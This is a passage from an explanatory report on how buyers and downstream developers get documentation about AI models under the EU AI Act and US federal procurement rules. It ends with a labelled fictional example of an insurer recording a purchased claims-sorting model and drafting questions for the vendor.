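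A question about why the model fails on long documents seems to qualify if the developer's product handles long documents. A request for the exact data mixture so that the developer can retrain the model probably doesn't qualify. Many requests between these are open to argument, and a vendor that wants to say little can call almost anything about training a trade secret. Developers will probably get better answers if they explain which feature or legal duty each question relates to. A vendor that hasn't signed the Code must still comply with Article 53, but it hasn't promised to answer within 14 days.

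Signatories must update the documentation when the model changes, and keep earlier versions of it until ten years after the model came onto the market. Hosted models have much shorter lives, and under this rule the documentation for OpenAI's first version of GPT-5 would outlast the model by more than eight years. The Code doesn't require vendors to keep the model itself, and it only requires them to give developers the latest version of the documentation. A developer should therefore save a dated copy of each form it receives.

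Anyone who receives information from the form has to respect its confidentiality. A company could therefore use the form to check its own product but may not be free to publish the form or show it to a customer or researcher who wants to reproduce the company's results.

### Fine-tuned and open-source models

A company that modifies a general-purpose model can become the provider of a new one, with its own duties under Article 53. The Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest that this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original model. Most fine-tuning uses far less. Cursor says it used about three times as much computing for Composer 2 as was used to train the base model, so it probably passed the threshold.

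Even then, the company only has to document its own modification and name the model it started from. This is sensible because the company usually doesn't know how the original vendor made the base model. But a developer who builds on the modified model needs documents from both companies and may have no relationship with the original vendor. If the modification is too small to count, there may be no second form.

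Many open-source models are exempt from the form. A model qualifies only if its vendor releases it under a free and open-source licence and publishes its weights, along with information on its architecture and use. Latham & Watkins point out that the exemption doesn't cover models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable ones. A model whose licence has unusual conditions, such as Kimi K2.5's requirement that large businesses display its name, might not qualify.

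Developers who build on an exempt model can therefore have less right to documentation than customers of a closed one. However, they can read the architecture and the exact number of parameters from the files and compute the hash themselves. The vendor must also still publish a training-data summary, which has its own field for model dependencies. Downstream developers mainly lose the vendor's account of how it processed its data and the right to ask follow-up questions. Good open-source model developers publish that account voluntarily, but they don't have to answer questions posted on a model's Hugging Face page.

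### Article 25 and high-risk systems

The Act sets stricter rules for systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists the main areas, which include hiring, education and credit scoring. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants, for example, must document the whole system, even if another company made the language model inside it.

Article 25 requires a written agreement between that company and the supplier of any component. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other assistance the company needs to meet its obligations. This could cover much more than the form, including test results and notice of changes. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model, so an open-source vendor that doesn't have to provide a form may still need an agreement. It isn't clear how this would work when a developer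 downloads the weights without the vendor's knowledge.

Latham & Watkins' *Deciphering the EU AI Act* gives December 2, 2027 as the new date for the high-risk obligations, which were originally due on August 2, 2026. Developers choosing a model now should still ask for the agreement before they build, because they will have less leverage once their product depends on the vendor.

Without a good agreement with the model's vendor, a company that sells hiring software could know less about the model's training than the inspector assessing the software. National authorities can obtain parts of the vendor's form through the AI Office when they need them to assess a high-risk system.

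### Testing a completed summary: Apertus 1.5

Completed forms are normally confidential, but anyone can read the public summaries of training data. The Commission's template for these summaries has three sections, covering general information, a list of data sources, and data processing. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) note in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* that the summaries are meant to help people such as copyright holders exercise their rights, and that under the Act they should be comprehensive rather than technically detailed. Vendors have until August 2, 2027 to publish a summary for models that were on the market before August 2, 2025.

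Apertus 1.5 is a good test because its developers try to be open about everything. Two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, released it with the national supercomputing centre in July 2026, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) describes the training data as "fully transparent and reproducible".

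| Level of reproduction | What developers can get from their part of the form | What anyone can get from the Apertus 1.5 summary |
|---|---|---|
| Recompute results | Nothing | Nothing |
| Test the same model again | Name and version; required hardware and software | Names and a link to the weights |
| Repeat the fine-tuning | Name of the base model, if the vendor modified an existing one | Link to version 1's data-preparation code |
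| Retrain the base model | Categories of data source; short account of data processing | Names of the main datasets and a link to the full list; version 1's code for preparing text; version 1.5's code for images and audio |

For retraining, the Apertus summary is much better than the form and better than Meta's description of LLaMA's data. It names and links to public datasets such as FineWeb-2, a cleaned collection of web pages in more than 1,000 languages, and gives the total amount of text as 17 trillion tokens. If the developers publish all the code they promise, nobody would have to guess which filter they used to choose web pages, as the RedPajama team had to with LLaMA.

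In July, however, the code for preparing version 1.5's text was still "soon to come". The institute describes the process as very similar to version 1's, with slight changes to the implementation, but an outsider can't check this without the new code.

Someone rebuilding the data from the summary would run into several other uncertainties.

- Most of the dataset links don't specify a revision, so the contents could change.
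- The developers excluded datasets whose licences require users to share derived works on the same terms. But the summary lists one speech collection, People's Speech, as partly under such a licence, and doesn't say whether they left that part out.
- They removed pages from websites that had opted out of AI crawling as of January 2025, although the data runs to April 2026. Perhaps they used a newer list for the newer pages, or perhaps they didn't.
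- They ticked "yes" for creating synthetic data, but gave no details of what it was or which model wrote it.

The summary also omits the proportions of the datasets and nearly all the training settings, because the template doesn't require them. These have to come from other documents. For the first version of Apertus, EPFL's *Apertus* lists the training code, documentation of the datasets, and weights with intermediate checkpoints among the published materials. The developers voluntarily released most of what an outsider would need to retrain the model.

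### How other vendors' summaries compare

The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, where Blankvoort and Pandit work, looks for these summaries and grades them. Its method has 242 checks. Each summary gets one grade for transparency (whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct) and another for usefulness (whether people can find and understand it). In early December 2026, the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries and 46 models that seemed to need one but didn't have it.

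| Model | Vendor | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias 1.0 | Pleias | A | A+ |
| Apertus 1.5 | Swiss AI Initiative | B+ | A+ |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | B+ | B+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 / Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | D | F |

Developers that already published their data or took an interest in open data did best, because they had less to hide and had probably already written down most of the information. The largest companies mostly got a C or C+ for transparency and a D+ or C for usefulness.

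These grades measure how well a vendor completed the template, not how easily an outsider could reproduce the model. For example, the summary for the first version of Apertus scored 92.9 percent for transparency in March, according to AI Accountability Lab's *Apertus* (2026). In August version 1.5 scored only 54.2 percent, although its list of public datasets again got full marks. AI Accountability Lab's *Apertus v1.5* (2026) explains that the developers had ticked "yes" for using crawlers but left out all the details. The grade later rose to the B+ in the table. The Lab had also given full marks for the section on synthetic data, where the developers had again ticked "yes" without giving details, so the method doesn't seem to have caught every omission.

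The written comments are more useful than the grades. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (AI Accountability Lab, 2026) reports that most vendors say they used Common Crawl but not which version. The version was also one of the details the RedPajama team couldn't find in Meta's paper in 2023. No vendor had listed the websites it crawled, although the template requires domains. Some used vague wording, such as Microsoft's statement that it "may use" a measure to filter illegal content, which leaves open whether it did.

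It could also be hard to tell which model a summary covered. Google published one document for a whole family of models, while Anthropic and Mistral published separate ones that often showed important differences within a family. OpenAI had a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI might not need a second summary if Sol is a modification of Luna, but outsiders don't know whether it is.

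### Enforcement since August 2026

The number of summaries has grown quickly. Blankvoort and colleagues found only five in January 2026, none of them from the major vendors. The Lab found 39 by August 7 and 80 by December. In August the only Chinese company with a summary was MiniMax, but by December ByteDance, Tencent and DeepSeek had published them too. The start of enforcement probably caused much of the increase, though vendors also released many new models in this period and the Lab may have become better at searching.

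The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler's company represents model vendors in the EU and had found the regulators very cooperative until then. That week, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that more than 30 companies had received questions about copyright. The Commission had contacted developers that hadn't published the training-data summary or hadn't answered its informal questions.

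Vendors that ignore the rules risk a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). The Commission can also demand documents, test a model itself or order changes. So far, published accounts of its work on documentation mention questions but no fines. The Commission has since turned some of its attention to safety. In November, Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that it was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

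The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) lets downstream developers report a vendor that has failed to provide the required documentation. The developer must give its name, explain why it counts as a downstream developer, and include enough information for the Commission to assess the complaint. The Commission handles complaints confidentially, but a vendor could probably guess who complained if only one customer had asked for the form. A developer should send its request in writing and keep any reply, because a dated request with no answer after 14 days would be good evidence against a vendor that signed the Code.

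## US government purchasing: what agencies ask of model vendors

Developers in the EU can cite a law when they ask a vendor for documentation, while US federal agencies mostly get it by making the request part of the purchase. Since December 2025, a memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agency spending and management, has required agencies to request certain documents whenever they buy a large language model. In October 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs contracts that many agencies buy through, introduced a standard clause for these purchases.

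OMB wanted to check that models are truthful and politically neutral, and GSA mainly wanted to protect government data. Some of what they ask for also helps with reproduction, though neither office was trying to make models reproducible.

### The four items every agency must request

*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), by OMB's director, tells agencies how to carry out the executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". Under the order's first principle, a model must answer factual questions truthfully and admit uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. Under the second, it must be nonpartisan, and its developers must not intentionally build in political judgments that users haven't asked for and can't readily see.

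The memorandum, M-26-04, covers any language model an agency buys, including one inside a larger software product, but not national security systems. Agencies have to put the requirements in new solicitations (invitations to bid). They should also add them to existing contracts where practicable, and do so before extending a contract. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless OMB decides otherwise.

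| What the agency must request | What it contributes to reproduction |
|---|---|
| Acceptable use policy | Almost nothing |
| Model, system or data cards | Often a summary of the training, the known risks and some test scores |
| Tutorials, developer guides or similar resources | Possibly the version names and settings needed to test the model again |
| A way for users to report outputs that violate the principles | Nothing directly, though dated reports could help show when a model's behaviour changed |

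Only the cards are likely to describe how the developer made the model. Vought notes that vendors rarely produce all three kinds, and any one of them meets the requirement as worded. A general email inbox is enough for the last item. Many vendors could therefore comply by sending links to pages they had already published. This is little work for vendors, but an agency gets whatever the developer chose to write for the public. Any test scores on a card will probably lack some of the settings needed to repeat the tests, as Reuel and colleagues found with published scores generally.

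OMB expects more documentation from agencies that develop a language model themselves. It should cover at least how they pretrained and trained the model, how they evaluated it and what controls they built in. An agency that buys a model can ask the vendor for more detail about training, but it doesn't have to.

### The further items an agency may request

An agency that needs more assurance, for example because the public will use the model, can ask for additional information. Some of these optional items would help someone test the same model again.

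The system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with each user's question, is probably the most useful item to request. Vought suggests asking for it mainly to see how the model should respond when information is incomplete or open to interpretation. If a chatbot's answers change from one year to the next, the agency can compare the two prompts to see whether new instructions might be responsible. An agency can also ask which types of output the vendor's filters block.

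Another item covers the results and method of the vendor's tests for bias. One method uses pairs of prompts on political topics. For example, a tester might repeatedly ask for a poem praising a Republican senator and another praising a Democratic one, then compare how often the model refuses each request. The agency can run the same test if the vendor supplies the prompts, the settings and the rule for counting refusals, but it has to trust the result if the vendor supplies only a score.

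The questions about training are much narrower. An agency can ask what the developer did during and after pretraining that would affect the accuracy of the model's answers. A developer could reply that it fine-tuned the model on questions with verified answers, without mentioning the data mixture or any restarts. Vought also tells agencies to limit additional requests to matters directly relevant to the two principles, so it would be hard to use the memorandum to ask for a learning rate or a random seed. However, an agency can use the documents it receives more broadly to compare bids if the solicitation includes the relevant criteria.

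Agencies can also ask about any training or development outside the United States, including the type of work and the country, and about changes made to comply with foreign regulations. An honest answer about a product like Composer 2 would probably have mentioned China but could have omitted Kimi, because the memorandum contains no express request for the name of a base model.

The last item lets an agency ask a vendor that isn't the model's direct developer what it added to alter the model's output, such as fine-tuning, filters, classifiers or a system prompt. This is useful because the original developer's model card can't describe changes that another company made later. But a company that fine-tunes someone else's model and sells it under a new name might call itself the developer and skip the question. An agency can avoid this by asking every vendor which earlier models its product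 was built from.

### Resellers, weights and open-source models

Agencies often buy models through resellers or as part of a software platform. Vought acknowledges that these vendors may know little about how the model was made, and that learning more depends on the developer's cooperation. He tells agencies to take this into account but doesn't say what to do if the developer refuses. An agency that can buy from either the developer or a reseller should probably find out which can supply better documents before comparing prices.

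He also advises agencies to avoid, where practicable, forcing vendors to disclose sensitive technical data such as weights. This is reasonable for the memorandum's purpose, since an agency can check a model's truthfulness by asking it questions. It is a bigger problem for reproduction, because without the weights an agency can't test the model again after the vendor retires it, and a court or an inspector general may want to know only then why it gave a certain answer. A contract could instead require the vendor to preserve the weights for some years without handing them over, as Anthropic already promises for its publicly released models.

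Agencies don't have to apply the memorandum to models they acquire under a free, open-source licence, although they should have a procedure for checking such models before use. OLMo and Marin are easy to check because their records are public. But many permissively licensed models have little documentation on their model pages, and an agency that downloads one has no vendor to question.

Vought advises agencies to identify the relevant requirements in the contract as "material to eligibility and payment". This supports ending the contract for default if a vendor breaks the requirements and refuses to correct the problem. Vought also suggests that agencies consider requiring updated documents, but doesn't insist on it. Suppose a contract does require them, and the vendor moves its chatbot to a new model but never sends the new model's card. The vendor could argue that this is a minor lapse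 because the chatbot still works. The "material" wording gives the agency a stronger case.

### GSA's March draft

GSA's draft clause *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), released for comment in March, went well beyond M-26-04. Within 30 days of winning a contract, a contractor would have had to disclose every AI system it used to do the work. It could have used only American systems, with no components that non-US entities had made, developed or controlled. On request, it would have had to supply existing documentation on matters such as how the system makes decisions, its known biases and limits, and how it was tested.

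Some less prominent terms would have been especially useful for reproduction. A system that worked in several steps had to give the government a summary of those steps, including which model it had sent a request to and why. Before replacing a model, the contractor had to make a reasonable effort to offer the old and new versions side by side, for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 days for a minor one. During that time, the agency could ask both models the same questions and save the answers.

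Other terms would have made reproduction harder. At the end of a contract, the contractor had to delete all government data and "custom developments" unless the agency directed otherwise in writing. Custom developments included any model fine-tuned for the government, so an agency that did not give that direction could lose a model it owned and be unable to test it again. The agency could export its data, including past conversations, but only before the deletion.

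### From the June revision to the final clause

GSA published a revised draft on June 17. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) compares it with the March version. GSA had dropped the outright ban on foreign components and allowed incidental ones, such as open-source software, if they created no security risk or foreign control.

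The June draft also divided suppliers into four roles, each with its own duties. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), a developer trains the underlying model or makes it available, a system operator hosts it, an integrator adapts it for a particular use, and a service provider delivers the finished product. For Composer 2, Moonshot would roughly be the developer, Fireworks the system operator, and Cursor both the integrator and the service provider. (The example only illustrates the roles, because the draft's limits on foreign control might well have excluded a Chinese model.) This division was sensible because each company holds a different part of the model's history.

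The main contractor had to pass the relevant duties on to each supplier or get an attestation, a statement from the supplier that it had met the requirements. An attestation is a poor substitute for documentation when someone is trying to reproduce a result, because a host can truthfully attest that it follows the rules without telling the agency which software or settings it uses.

The requirements for change notices were better. Contractors had to give 30 days' warning before adding, replacing or materially changing a model or supplier. According to Letson and colleagues, every notice had to describe the change, the systems it affected, any drawbacks, how the contractor had evaluated it and whether it could be reversed. Such a notice is close to a decision record, but it didn't have to include the alternatives or the reason for the choice. Under the March draft, contractors at least had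 to state the purpose of any change that made a model less safe or less accurate.

Industry objected most to the duties for suppliers. BSA, a software trade group, complained that contractors have no way to "flow up" requirements to model developers. PSC (2026), which represents government contractors, called the duties unworkable for open-weight developers, and ACT (2026), another trade group, wanted GSA to exempt such developers if they don't host services. The objection is convincing for downloaded models, because a developer that posts a file online may have no contract with anyone who uses it. It is weaker when a contractor pays for access to a hosted model, because even a small contractor with little influence over a large developer can choose a different one, and the government is a big enough customer that some developers would probably accept the requirements.

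GSA issued the final clause at the end of September. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the clause is a "class deviation", which lets GSA depart from its own regulations before formally changing them. The clause took effect on October 19 and remains policy until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking, which has no dates yet. The wording is final for current contracts, but GSA could still change it.

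| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | AI systems in general | Language models that process government data, except incidental uses and models inside common commercial products | Language models that process government data, including those in document and productivity tools |
| Which suppliers | Any that provide, operate or license the AI system | Four roles, each with its own duties | Subcontractors that handle government data |
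| Foreign components | Banned | Allowed if incidental and without security or control risks | Contractors need not pass the foreign-control terms on for fully open models or open-source components |
| Contractor's liability for the cost of removing a system | No cap | A cap, with the percentage left blank | 25 percent of the affected order |

The final clause drops the four roles. A company now counts as a subcontractor only if it supplies something for the contract and handles government data, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. Nvidia had asked for a similar rule over the summer, when its head of external affairs wrote that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship".

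This is a good rule for protecting data but a poor one for tracing a model's history. The developer of a base model may be the only party that knows how the model was trained, even if it never sees an agency's data. Under the final clause, a developer that only publishes weights would seem to have no duties, even if the finished product depends heavily on its work. The contractor must still provide documentation but can't include information it doesn't have.

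The terms for open models are more helpful. To count as "fully open", a model must have its architecture, weights, code and datasets publicly available for inspection, which is most of what an outsider needs to retrain it. Contractors don't have to pass on the foreign-control terms for these models, but this exception doesn't cover models with only their weights published. This gives foreign developers a modest commercial reason to publish their data and code. Apertus might benefit, though the code missing from version 1.5 could have been a problem in July.

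### Testing by the agency itself

Under the final clause, the government can supplement documents with its own automated tests of a model for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content", and can stop using the model at any time. Contractors must report a material change within seven days if it significantly worsens the model's bias, safeguards, performance or truthfulness. In the drafts, the seven days began when the contractor identified the problem, so a contractor that rarely tested its product might have had little to report. The faults that vLLM's engineer found in the software around Kimi K2 show how easily a serious problem can go unnoticed. An agency that reruns a fixed set of questions every month would have a better chance of catching such a problem.

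Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, recommends that private buyers follow the clause in combining notice of a change with access to the new model and the right to test it. This is good advice, because notice alone doesn't let a buyer compare the two models.

Outsiders may be unable to repeat the government's tests, however, because both drafts let the government keep its questions and methods secret, even from the contractor. Secrecy prevents accidents like Marin's training on GSM8K, but a contractor that fails a secret test can't tell whether the fault is in the model or the scoring. The June draft partly addressed this by requiring the government to explain the basis for ending a contract.

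Even if the questions were public, two evaluators who define "unsolicited ideological content" differently could give the same saved answers different scores. In Will's *‘Hallelujah’* (2026), a survey of reactions to the final clause, Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation supports testing models for bias but says she doesn't know exactly what the phrase means. An agency that wants others to be able to check its result should write down its definition before testing, with several examples of answers that pass and fail.

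The agency should also save the answers itself. The June draft required contractors to process government data automatically, without their staff reading it, and to keep the data out of their logs. This protects privacy, but a contractor's logs might then show that a request took place without showing the question or the answer.

### What vendors disclose, and the GovAI Coalition's FactSheet

Vendors' objections are easier to find than the information they give agencies. M-26-04 doesn't require agencies to publish the documents they receive, and GSA's March draft would have barred the government from disclosing confidential ones unless the law required it. The main refusal on the public record concerns trade secrets. Under the June draft, contractors need not disclose source code, weights or trade secrets, which Crowell & Moring see as a direct response to industry's concerns.

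At the local level, the GovAI Coalition, a network of public agencies that began in San José, California, publishes an AI FactSheet for vendors to complete, with questions on topics such as training data and performance. The buyer chooses the questions in a FactSheet, whereas under M-26-04 an agency can accept a card that the developer wrote for other purposes. A common form makes it easier to compare vendors and notice blank answers, but it takes more work to complete, and a reseller may not know the answers. A city could reduce the work by accepting a link to an existing card wherever the card answers the question. It could also ask the vendor to mark each remaining item as unknown, confidential or not applicable, so that the city knows whether to ask the developer, offer a confidentiality agreement or move on.

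## Worked example: recording a bought model and questioning its vendor

Private companies can also write their own questions for vendors, as the cities in the GovAI Coalition do. Suppose an insurer wants to buy ClaimSorter, a product that reads each new claim and suggests one of four queues: quick payment, ordinary review, injury specialists or fraud investigators. A staff member then confirms the queue. The vendor made ClaimSorter by fine-tuning Alder-8B, an open-weight language model from a company called Alder Labs, and runs it on an outside host's servers. The companies, models and test results are all fictional.

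The insurer won't receive the fine-tuned weights or the training data, so its record can support only recomputing results from saved outputs and retesting the same version. The record should also show which parts of the product's history Alder Labs, the vendor and the host each hold.

### The G7 inventory

The insurer doesn't have to design the record from nothing. In May 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries published a template for an AI bill of materials. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group lists 50 elements in seven groups:

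- the inventory itself (10 elements), such as its author, date and signature
- the whole system (9), such as its components and where data flows
- models (13), such as version, hash, licence and training methods
- datasets (10), such as provenance, licence and sensitivity
- infrastructure (2), meaning supporting software and hardware
- security (4), such as controls and known vulnerabilities
- performance (2), meaning security tests and operating measures such as uptime.

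None of these is mandatory, and in *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), the French agency ANSSI says it expects the list to change as the technology does.

The name of a base model goes in the "model description", together with the model's abilities and limits. This free text is hard to search. If researchers found a serious flaw in Alder-8B, the insurer would want to search the inventories of all its products for models derived from that model. The template also lets authors record a link between two components when one is "largely derived" from the other, so the insurer should ask for the link as well as the description.

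*Driving AI Transparency* (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026), a memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, suggests recording a model's identifier and hash as well as its name, because several models can share a name and organisations abbreviate names differently. It also suggests separating a model's supplier (where the user got it) from its origin (who made it) and its lineage (which models it came from). If ClaimSorter's vendor had downloaded Alder-8B from a stranger's page, the origin would still be Alder Labs, but the supplier would be the stranger, who might have altered the file.

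Friedman and Leiserson also doubt that the G7 list can serve as a minimum, because it is optional and some elements, such as "security controls", are open-ended. The criticism is fair, since one vendor could describe its security controls in a sentence and another in twenty pages. A buyer can address both problems by stating in the contract which elements it needs and in how much detail.

An inventory also needs a file format that software can read. The *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), written by the US cybersecurity agency CISA with 17 partner organisations, identifies two widely used formats, SPDX and CycloneDX. Both began with ordinary software, and their maintainers have been adding ways to describe models, datasets and lineage. The insurer should accept either, since requiring a particular one would create work for the vendor without adding information.

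The G7 agencies tell authors to write "unknown" when they lack a value for any of four elements: the system's version, the model's version, the model's hash, and the version of the tool that made the inventory. CISA's rule for ordinary software is better because it covers every required field and requires the author to state whether a missing value is unknown or withheld. The distinction matters because a vendor may have a commercial reason to withhold the name of its base model, but if it doesn't know the name, it has lost track of what its own product is built on.

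### The NIST templates

Amironesei and Dunietz's July 2026 draft for NIST covers public documents about datasets and models. Its model template has eight fields. Identification is required, governance is recommended, and intended use, usage rights, design, training, evaluation and maintenance are optional. NIST plans to propose the final version as a basis for an international standard, which would also be voluntary.

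The draft includes a more detailed "default profile", which splits the eight fields into subfields. The training field becomes recommended, but "lineage", the subfield for base models, is still optional. A vendor could therefore leave out its base model, as Cursor did when it launched Composer 2, and still claim that its document conforms. The document must, however, have its own version number.

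The profile is also inconsistent about the model's version. It requires version information under some conditions, but at most recommends the version identifier and release date within it. This is probably an editing mistake, because the matching profile for datasets requires both if outsiders can get access to the dataset.

Buyers can fix these gaps without waiting for NIST. Amironesei and Dunietz let anyone write a new profile, which can make an optional field required but can't relax a requirement. A group of insurers could write one that requires the base model, its version and the release date. Each vendor would then have to fill it in only once for the whole group.

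The two templates overlap less than one might expect.

| What the insurer wants to know | G7 inventory | NIST default profile |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | In the model description, plus a "derived" link | Optional |
| Whether a file has changed | Hash, or "unknown" if the author has no access to the file | Optional signature |
| Training data | Ten elements on datasets | Recommended reference to a dataset document |
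| Synthetic data | How the vendor made it | Recommended: the software used and the share of the data |
| System prompt | No element | Outside its scope |
| Filters | Among the security controls | Outside its scope |
| Host | Partly, under data flow and infrastructure | Only how outsiders can get access to the model |
| Accuracy at the task | Only through a linked document, such as a model card | Recommended |

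NIST's draft covers only a model's architecture and weights, because NIST judged methods for documenting whole systems to be less mature. It therefore leaves out everything the vendor and host have added around ClaimSorter's model. The G7 inventory covers the system but has no element for the system prompt, which could easily determine whether a borderline claim goes to the fraud investigators. The insurer needs parts of both templates and a few fields of its own.

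### The filled-in record

The insurer fills in what it can before sending the vendor a long request. It reads the public pages, asks the salesperson basic questions and runs a trial on 1,000 recent claims that experienced staff have already sorted. All the claims date from after the release of ClaimSorter 2.3, so the vendor can't have trained that version on them. The dates in the table are from November 2026.

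| Field | Value | Source | Date | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product version | ClaimSorter 2.3 | Own test (settings screen) | Nov 3 | Whether the number changes when only the model or prompt does |
| Base model | Alder-8B | Vendor's statement | Nov 5 | Which of two releases, March or June |
| Base model's licence | Commercial use allowed, with attribution | Public page | Nov 6 | Whether the vendor gives the attribution |
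| Base model's hash | One for each release | Own test (downloaded files) | Nov 6 | Which file the vendor started from |
| Fine-tuned model's hash | Unknown | No access to the file | Nov 6 | The hash, which the vendor could compute |
| Fine-tuning data | 60,000 past claims from other insurers | Vendor's statement | Nov 5 | Who labelled the claims, and by what rule |
| Synthetic data | Some; details withheld | Vendor's statement | Nov 5 | The amount, and which model wrote it |
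| System prompt and filters | Withheld | Vendor's statement | Nov 5 | Their content and when they last changed |
| Host | A cloud company with servers in Ireland | Public page (privacy notice) | Nov 6 | The serving software, and whether the host compresses the weights |
| Temperature | 0 | Vendor's statement | Nov 5 | The other settings |
| Vendor's score on injury claims | 94 percent sent to specialists | Vendor's statement | Nov 5 | How many claims, and what counts as an injury claim |
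| Insurer's score on injury claims | 102 of 120 (85 percent) sent to specialists | Own test | Nov 16 | Why it is lower than the vendor's |
| Insurer's overall score | 880 of 1,000 in the queue that staff chose | Own test | Nov 16 | How often two members of staff would agree |
| Repeatability | 3 of 200 claims changed queue on a second run | Own test | Nov 17 | The cause |

The source column stops people from later treating a salesperson's remark as a measurement. For instance, the insurer hasn't verified that the temperature is 0. The repeatability test is consistent with that setting, but another setting could produce a similar result.

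The insurer's score of 85 percent on injury claims is based on only 120 claims, so a reasonable range for the true figure is about 78 to 90 percent. The vendor's score of 94 percent on injury claims is outside that range, so bad luck in the choice of claims probably doesn't explain the gap.

The table is a summary, so nobody could recompute 880 from it. The insurer also has to keep a file of every test claim, with the queue staff chose, ClaimSorter's answer, the time and the displayed version number. Claims contain medical and financial details, so the insurer should restrict access to this file and decide how long to keep it.

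When a value changes, the insurer should add a new dated row and leave the old one in place. CISA recommends a new inventory for every software version, but acknowledges that hosted products change so often that this could overwhelm both sides. A sensible compromise for ClaimSorter would be a new inventory whenever the model, prompt, filters, host or settings change, but not when the vendor only rearranges the interface.

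### The decision record

Neither template has a place for a buyer's reasons. The insurer writes them in a separate note:

> On November 20, 2026, the claims director and the head of data chose ClaimSorter 2.3 as the preferred product for sorting home and motor claims. The purchase depends on the vendor's answers to the insurer's questions. ClaimSorter put 880 of the 1,000 test claims in the right queue. The two alternatives they considered were the current keyword rules, which got 710 right, and a small model that the insurer's team trained on its past claims, which got 840 right. They preferred ClaimSorter because of its higher score and because staff confirm every queue, so most mistakes would cause a delay and not a wrong payment. The head of injury claims disagreed, because ClaimSorter missed 18 injury claims and a delay can matter to an injured customer. The claims director and the head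 of data will reconsider if the vendor changes the model or host, or if the overall score in a later test falls below 85 percent.

The disagreement is worth recording so that later readers know which weakness people were already aware of. The conditions for reconsidering the product are just as useful to record, because without them a product tends to stay in place until something goes badly wrong.

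A reader might also ask whether ClaimSorter's lead of 40 claims over the insurer's own model is real. Both models sorted the same claims, so the ones that matter are those that only one of them got right. ClaimSorter alone was right on 80 and the insurer's model alone on 40. A standard test for paired results gives:

z = (80 − 40) / √(80 + 40) ≈ 3.65

If the two models were equally good, a gap this large in either direction would occur about once in 4,000 tries, so the lead is almost certainly real for claims like these.

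The note can't include the vendor's reason for picking Alder-8B over other base models. Only the vendor knows that reason, and it may not have written it down.

### What a signed file proves

The insurer's record has two hashes for Alder-8B, one for each release. A hash shows only whether a file has changed. A digital signature adds evidence of who vouched for the file. The signer has two matching keys, keeps the private one secret and publishes the other:

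signature = Sign(private key, hash of the file)

Verify(public key, hash of the file, signature) = valid or invalid

If anyone alters a single character, the hash changes and the signature is no longer valid. A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed this exact file. The insurer can be sure the key belongs to Alder Labs only if it got the public key from a source it trusts, and even then the signature doesn't show whether someone has stolen the private key.

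A signature doesn't make a statement true. If the vendor signs an inventory that names Alder-8B as the base model, the insurer can prove that the vendor made this claim, which would help in a dispute, but the vendor could still be wrong or lying. A signed model file may come from badly labelled data, and a signed test report may contain a mistake.

Signatures also don't show the insurer which file a host is running. The vendor could sign the fine-tuned weights, and the host could check the signature when it loads them, but the insurer has no file to check. Even a host running the right file can provide worse service, as Kimi K2's hosts did.

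Hashes can still help when a vendor wants to keep something secret. The vendor could give the insurer a hash of the system prompt with each release, so the insurer could tell when the prompt changed without seeing it. The vendor could also list its training files with their hashes and give the insurer a single hash of that list. In a dispute three years later, a reviewer could check that the vendor was presenting the same files. This wouldn't prove that the vendor had trained the model on those files, and until someone checked the hashes, the insurer would have to trust the vendor to report them honestly.

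### The request to the vendor

The insurer now asks the vendor for the information missing from its record. It gives a reason for each request, because a vendor that understands the purpose can sometimes suggest another way to achieve it.

1. **The exact base model**, including its release and where the vendor downloaded it. The insurer needs this to look up known faults, read the right licence and test the right file.
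2. **All later training**, with dates, the sources of the data and the rules for labelling it. A model learns to copy its labels, so a poor rule can cause mistakes that the overall score hides.
3. **Synthetic data**, including its share of the training data and the name and version of each model that wrote it. That model's terms may restrict the use of its output, and unwanted traits can spread between models that share a base.
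4. **The system prompt, the filters and any rules that override the model.** A new prompt can change the product's answers as much as a new model can.
5. **Test methods and raw results**, with one row per test claim, the correct queue, ClaimSorter's answer and the definition of each queue. With these, the insurer can recompute the score and try its own definitions. The vendor can remove the text of the claims to protect customers.
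6. **The host and settings**, including the serving software, any compression of the weights and the settings for generating answers. The same weights can behave differently on another host.
7. **Thirty days' notice of changes** to any of the above, with access to the old and new versions during that time. The insurer can then run the same claims through both.
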